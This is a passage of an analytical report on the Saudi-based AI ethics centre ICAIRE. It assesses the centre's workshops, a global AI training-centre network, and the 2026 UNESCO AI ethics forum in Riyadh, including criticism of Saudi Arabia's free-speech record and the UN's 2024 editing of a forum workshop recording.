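In 2025 ICAIRE held a series of in-person and online meetings on applying AI ethics in practice. AI specialists and academics from Oman, Bahrain, Egypt, Morocco, Jordan, Libya and Palestine took part, according to Alriyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Discusses Ethical Use of AI with Arab Countries*, a Saudi Press Agency report. UNESCO, the Arab League, ICESCO, the Gulf Cooperation Council and the Arab Information and Communication Technologies Organization also sent representatives.

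The report doesn't say that any of the seven countries sent an official delegation, though its headline suggests talks between governments. This matters because a professor can share an idea at home but can't commit a ministry to it. The seven make up only a third of the Arab League's members other than Saudi Arabia, and they don't include the United Arab Emirates or Qatar, which have both spent heavily on AI.

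ICAIRE called for clear standards and practical measures on AI ethics and urged "relevant authorities" to adopt them. The news report doesn't specify the standards. If ICAIRE meant UNESCO's Recommendation, all seven countries had already adopted it. They might still lack the laws, public bodies and checks on particular AI systems needed to put it into practice, and a general appeal to adopt standards doesn't help much with those.

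UNESCO's readiness assessment, on which ICAIRE had held two sessions by early 2024, would be a more concrete step. But the account of the 2025 meetings doesn't mention any country that agreed to an assessment or changed a policy, and none of the twelve stories in ICAIRE's newsroom announces one. A country can also do an assessment directly with UNESCO, so a completed assessment alone would not show that ICAIRE had helped. Better evidence would be a national report that credits the centre, or a law or government guideline whose drafters had worked with it.

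Kuwait's ambassador, Türkiye's deputy ambassador and Yemen's chargé d'affaires have visited ICAIRE's headquarters to hear about its work. The newsroom items on these visits don't announce any joint projects.

### Workshops for journalists

More than 350 media professionals took part in an online workshop that ICAIRE held with the Union of News Agencies of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 57 mostly Muslim-majority states. The workshop covered the ethics of using AI and the effects of "hallucinations", false statements that a language model presents as fact.

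News agencies are a sensible audience for this training because newspapers often reprint their stories almost word for word. If an agency publishes a fake quotation generated by AI, dozens of papers may repeat it. Teaching an agency to check AI-written text could therefore prevent errors in many papers.

The attendance figure comes from the organisers, and ICAIRE's short notice doesn't break it down by country or employer. With over 350 people online, the workshop was probably closer to a lecture than to practical training. Neither organiser seems to have reported a result such as agencies writing rules on AI afterwards, for example requiring editors to trace every quotation to its source before publication.

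ICAIRE also worked with SDAIA on an online session about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. SDAIA hosted the session as part of UNESCO's Global Media and Information Literacy Week in October 2025. One purpose was to showcase "the Kingdom's experience", according to the Saudi Press Agency, quoted in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia highlights ethical AI at UNESCO week* (2025). So the session was partly publicity for Saudi Arabia, although it also covered methods from other countries. The coverage doesn't include an attendance figure.

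### Kenya and the network of training centres

The most ambitious of these projects is the Global Network of AI Capacity-Building Centers, where "capacity-building" means training people and helping institutions to use and govern AI. The network grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted in 2024. It is meant to connect national centres so that countries with few AI specialists can use courses and expertise from elsewhere.

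Saudi Arabia, Kenya and ICAIRE co-hosted a high-level session on the network in Riyadh, with support from the UN's office for digital technology. A Saudi Gazette report republished by Zawya lists six countries that committed to join through national AI centres: Saudi Arabia, Kenya, China, India, Kazakhstan and Trinidad and Tobago. ICAIRE intends to join, as do Fudan University in China, the University of the West Indies and the African Institute for Capacity Development in Kenya, among others.

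Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, spoke of closing the AI gap in the "Global South" and helping institutions prepare. Participants didn't settle how to fund this work, though the session was partly meant to support a report by the UN Secretary-General on voluntary funding. Cisco, Oracle and WorldQuant University, an online university, said they were ready to support training. The news report doesn't include how much any of them would give or how many people they would teach.

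The organisers expected members to adopt a charter at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It's unclear whether they did, or whether the network now has staff, a budget or courses. The session in Riyadh led to promises to join, which is more than the meetings with Arab specialists seem to have achieved. An early sign of results for Kenya would be a course at the African Institute for Capacity Development that uses another member's teachers, materials or money.

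## The 2026 UNESCO forum in Riyadh and the dispute over Saudi Arabia as host

UNESCO launched the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in 2022 to help its member states put the Recommendation into practice. Ministers, officials, researchers and companies use it to compare AI policies, laws and institutions. The Czech Republic hosted the first forum, Slovenia the second and Thailand the third, and the European Union has helped fund it since 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The fourth took place in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026, alongside Saudi Arabia's Global AI Summit. Saudi Arabia was the first Arab country to host it, as UNA's *UNESCO highlights innovation topics* (2026) noted beforehand.

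The choice of host is open to objection because Saudi courts have sentenced people to decades in prison for social media posts, while the forum promotes a text that rejects mass surveillance. Rights groups objected strongly when Riyadh hosted a different UN meeting on digital policy in December 2024.

### Who ran the forum and who came

SDAIA organised the forum in partnership with UNESCO and ICAIRE, according to a Saudi Press Agency account carried by Xinhua's Arabic service. The agency's advance notice, published in Riyadh Daily as *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics*, gives ICAIRE a slightly lesser role, naming UNESCO as SDAIA's partner and describing the centre as "in cooperation". DevelopmentAid lists UNESCO and Saudi Arabia as the only co-hosts, with SDAIA and ICAIRE together representing the Kingdom. So although ICAIRE works under UNESCO's auspices, it helped host this event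 on the Saudi government's behalf.

ICAIRE's visible tasks were running the forum's registration page on its website, helping to organise a research workshop and issuing a joint statement. None of the organisers appears to have published the forum's cost or how they shared it.

Before the event, the Saudi Press Agency said 194 countries would take part. UNESCO has 194 member states, so the agency may have counted every country entitled to attend. On the day of the opening ceremony, it reported 1,200 participants, more than 100 speakers and more than 30 sessions and workshops. The 2025 forum in Bangkok had more than 2,700 participants from 90 countries, according to IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026). If the organisers counted participants the same way both times, the Riyadh forum had less than half as many.

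The forum's theme was international cooperation for responsible AI, and the sessions covered governance, training, responsible innovation and international policy. At the opening ceremony on 15 September, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, warned that AI governance was struggling to keep up with the technology, as Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reported. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, raised concerns about AI safety and control over AI's growing capabilities, and also mentioned jobs and the energy and water that data centres use.

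SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, cited Saudi Arabia's 2021 data protection law, its 2022 AI ethics principles and its 2026 national framework for managing AI risks. He also cited SAMAI, a national programme that has taught the basics of AI to more than a million people. Al-Eqtisadiah reports 1.2 million graduates and says a second phase will train specialists for energy, health, industry, education and agriculture. These are mostly SDAIA's achievements, and neither account of the speech mentions Elevate or the glossary.

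### The joint statement

Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE issued a joint statement after a closed ministerial meeting that Alghamdi and Regnér co-chaired. The fullest account, allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), lists SDAIA's president and ICAIRE's chairman as if they were two people. Asharq Al-Awsat makes clear that Alghamdi held both posts and was representing Saudi Arabia, as he had at the signing of the 2024 agreement.

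In the published extracts, participants mostly support what UNESCO's members had already accepted. They describe the Recommendation as a common framework for AI and stress cooperation among governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society. They ask for particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa, and for narrower gaps in access to AI skills and infrastructure.

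The most specific request is for UNESCO to give member states more help with national AI strategies, taking account of their different capacities, cultures and languages. UNESCO already does similar work through its readiness assessments. The extracts contain no deadline, budget or way to check progress, and they don't commit any government to passing a new law or assessing its own AI systems. The accounts of the meeting mention no follow-up either.

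It's also unclear which countries endorsed the text. According to allAfrica, whose report comes from Senegal's state news agency and relies on the Saudi Press Agency, the ministerial session ended with the statement's adoption. Asharq Al-Awsat says only that the three parties issued it. Both report about 60 "ministers and international representatives" at the forum as a whole, whereas Al-Eqtisadiah puts 60 ministers in the closed session. Al-Eqtisadiah also dates the session to Monday 14 September, a day earlier than the others.

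No official full text or list of endorsing states seems to be available, and a minister's presence in Riyadh is weak evidence that their government agreed to anything. The organisers of the session on AI training centres did name the six countries that committed to join the network.

The extracts don't mention mass surveillance, social scoring or freedom of expression, though the full text might. The statement builds on the Recommendation, so it indirectly supports the Recommendation's position on surveillance. But repeating that position in Riyadh, with the Saudi government as a co-issuer, would have meant considerably more than general support for ethical AI.

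### The research workshop

UNESCO, IRCAI and ICAIRE planned the research workshop for the first day of the forum. Their call for contributions, IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), appeared on 23 June with a deadline of 18 July. The theme was the Recommendation's first five years.

Researchers could make up to two submissions, each either an abstract of 500 to 1,000 words or a proposal for a panel of three or four speakers. The organisers promised peer review of every submission and gave priority to evidence-based, interdisciplinary work. The editorial board had two members: James Wright, an AI ethics researcher who has worked on UNESCO-related projects, and Davor Orlič, IRCAI's chief operating officer. Authors sent their work to IRCAI and any questions to UNESCO. ICAIRE was a co-organiser, but nothing in the call shows that it helped choose the papers.

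The call for papers left more room for criticism than the joint statement did. It asked for papers that "critically engage" with how governments had carried out the Recommendation, and listed communication and information among the possible topics. A study of facial recognition in Saudi cities would have fitted well. It is unclear whether anyone submitted one, and a researcher who had written one might not have wanted to present it in Riyadh.

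It's unclear what researchers presented. The organisers planned to publish extended abstracts as proceedings on 31 October. They also offered the best papers a place in a special journal collection, but gave no date for it. The Bangkok workshop led to a volume of 36 abstracts, and twelve of the papers received prizes or honourable mentions. UNESCO released that volume about seven months after the workshop. If the Riyadh proceedings take as long, they will appear in spring 2027.

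### What happened at the 2024 internet forum

The main precedent for the objection is the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting on internet policy that Riyadh hosted in December 2024. Human Rights Watch's *UN Censors Criticism of Saudi Arabia at Internet Conference* describes how the forum's secretariat, staffed by the UN, treated a workshop on the UN's cybercrime treaty. Human Rights Watch ran the workshop with ALQST, a Saudi rights group based in London. Lina al-Hathloul, ALQST's head of advocacy, spoke by video link because she feared arrest in Saudi Arabia, where her sister Loujain had been in prison.

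Al-Hathloul argued that Saudi Arabia's counter-terrorism and cybercrime laws define crimes so vaguely that the authorities can use them against peaceful speech. The secretariat posted a recording of the session, then deleted it on 19 December and took down the transcript. On 13 January 2025 it published an edited video that left out much of what al-Hathloul said, including examples of imprisoned activists and the point that some people had stayed away from Riyadh for their own safety. The secretariat also cut the names of people for whom the workshop held a moment of silence. The workshop also included case studies from Latin America, but Human Rights Watch found that the secretariat had removed only references to Saudi Arabia.

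UN officials also told Joey Shea, Human Rights Watch's Saudi Arabia researcher, that the host government had asked them to cancel her conference badge. The government had complained about a social media video in which Human Rights Watch described the case of Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a Saudi man in prison for his posts. Shea kept the badge. Secretariat staff confiscated Amnesty International leaflets about two prisoners, one in Saudi Arabia and the other in Angola. The Angolan case suggests that the staff weren't only protecting the host.

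Eco-Business' *Cradle of freedom?* reports that the UN told campaign groups not to single out leaders or entities for criticism. That restriction makes it hard to discuss human rights, because anyone complaining about a prison sentence has to mention who imposed it.

The Saudi prisoner in Amnesty's leaflets was Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor. A court sentenced her to 11 years in prison over posts about women's rights and photos of herself without traditional dress, according to Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia calls for humanitarian AI after tightening screws on rights protesters*. The article also reports that in September 2024 the authorities commuted a man's death sentence for posts on X to 30 years in prison. It names him as Nasser al-Ghamdi, but he is probably the Muhammad al-Ghamdi in Human Rights Watch's video. Campaigners at the forum publicised other cases, including that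 of Osama Khalid, who they said had received 32 years for writing on Wikipedia. Some of these sentences may since have changed on appeal.

Freedom House, a US group that rates countries' political freedom, ranked Saudi Arabia eighth from the bottom among 72 countries for internet freedom. It accused the government of using the 2024 forum to "sanitise its track record". Human Rights Watch argued more narrowly that the UN should not let a country host its meetings if some people can't take part freely. This argument is more persuasive because it concerns the meeting itself and doesn't depend on guesses about the host's motives.

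Statements by rights groups on the 2026 forum are hard to find, though a group may have published one that got little attention. The 2024 criticism was about a different event with a different secretariat, so it isn't evidence that UNESCO removed anything from the record in 2026 or that Saudi officials put pressure on participants. The lack of complaints also doesn't show that critics could speak freely, because most of the coverage came from state news agencies and Saudi newspapers, and people who feared arrest would presumably have stayed at home.

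The precedent shows a risk that UNESCO could have foreseen. It's unclear whether UNESCO tried to reduce that risk by promising to keep full recordings online or by asking the Saudi government to guarantee that speakers could name prisoners.

### How the UN, UNESCO and Saudi Arabia reply

In its defence, the UN said in 2024 that the workshop had broken the forum's code of conduct. Under the code, participants should discuss issues "rather than particular actors", including governments, and avoid personal attacks. The secretariat told Human Rights Watch that the decision was "non-appealable" and that it didn't take orders from host governments. But it didn't deny that the Saudi government had asked it to revoke Shea's badge.

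A literal reading of the code covers some of what al-Hathloul said, since she criticised a particular government. It's much harder to see how a moment of silence for prisoners counts as a personal attack. If Human Rights Watch is right that the cuts affected only Saudi Arabia, the secretariat also applied the rule unevenly.

A UN spokesman also told Computer Weekly that global agreement on digital policy required dialogue "with all countries". The forum gave this argument some support, because many campaigners went to Riyadh and criticised governments in the region while there. Some said it was their first visit to the country in ten years. The need for dialogue is a reason to hold the meeting, but it doesn't justify editing the record afterwards.

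UNESCO has given a similar reason for the 2026 forum, though not in answer to critics. Its Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, called the forum a chance to build international cooperation on AI and said that no country could govern AI alone, according to Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia*. He had made the same case in Paris the week before, according to QNA's *UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global Efforts* (2026). El-Enany does not mention Saudi Arabia's record on free speech in either account.

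The argument has some force. All of UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation, and it would achieve little if UNESCO promoted it only in countries that already protect free speech. Thailand, the previous host, also imprisons people for online posts, under its law against insulting the monarchy. But a country can take part without hosting, as ICAIRE's presence in Bangkok showed. To justify choosing Riyadh, UNESCO would need to show that hosting achieved more than taking part would have, such as a Saudi commitment UNESCO couldn't have got in Bangkok.

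The Saudi reply is about how to apply the Recommendation. Alghamdi told the forum that countries should share common principles but fit their policies to their own priorities and cultures. He also called for turning those principles into action, according to *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum* (Hassan, 2026).

Other Saudi officials talked more about the country's reputation. In Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*, the minister links the event to the Kingdom's growing international role. Hassan (2026), in *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*, reports that ICAIRE made a similar point the day after the forum closed, saying that Saudi Arabia now works on the responsible use of AI as well as on developing it. Most host governments talk like this, but these statements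 fit Freedom House's view that Saudi Arabia hosts such events partly for its image.

### Surveillance and free expression under the Recommendation

The Recommendation partly supports Alghamdi on national differences. Governments may choose measures that suit their own constitutions, but those measures should also conform to international human rights law, and the line on mass surveillance has no exception for culture or national priorities. A government following the text can choose how to prevent mass surveillance, whether through a new law, a regulator or rules on what its agencies may buy, but it can't permit such surveillance on cultural grounds.

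Saudi Arabia used looser wording in the Riyadh AI Declaration, which it issued at the 2024 internet forum. The declaration called for protecting people from "unauthorised surveillance" that uses AI, which would allow a state to monitor everyone if it authorised the surveillance itself. A spokeswoman told Computer Weekly that the UN Secretary-General had no intention of backing the declaration, whereas the statement Saudi Arabia obtained in 2026 carried UNESCO's name.

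Al-Eqtisadiah lists the seven Saudi principles on AI ethics as fairness, security, humanity, social and environmental benefits, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. None of these headings refers to surveillance or free expression, though the detailed guidance under them may.

The Recommendation covers free expression more narrowly than the critics' complaint does. Under it, governments should ensure that the people and organisations behind AI systems respect free expression when software generates, removes or ranks content. Long prison sentences for peaceful posts seriously violate free expression, but the Recommendation applies to them directly only if AI played a part, for example by finding the post or identifying its author. Duaa Dhainy, a researcher at the European Saudi Organization for Human Rights, told Computer Weekly that activists feared the government "will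 use AI to pursue human rights defenders". Their fear is understandable, since Dhainy also said the authorities had used software to spy on activists. But neither Human Rights Watch nor Computer Weekly gives evidence that AI helped to catch any of the prisoners they name.

AI surveillance would fall under the Recommendation. Al-Eqtisadiah's report on the forum links to another story in the paper, headlined on Saudi plans for an AI security monitoring system. Many countries use AI to analyse security camera footage, and the headline alone doesn't show whether this system would amount to mass surveillance. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment could examine whom the system would watch, how long it would keep the data and who could challenge its use.

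ICAIRE doesn't appear to have published an assessment of this kind, or any other study of Saudi surveillance or online speech. Its data-centre paper examines Saudi practice only on energy, emissions and cost.
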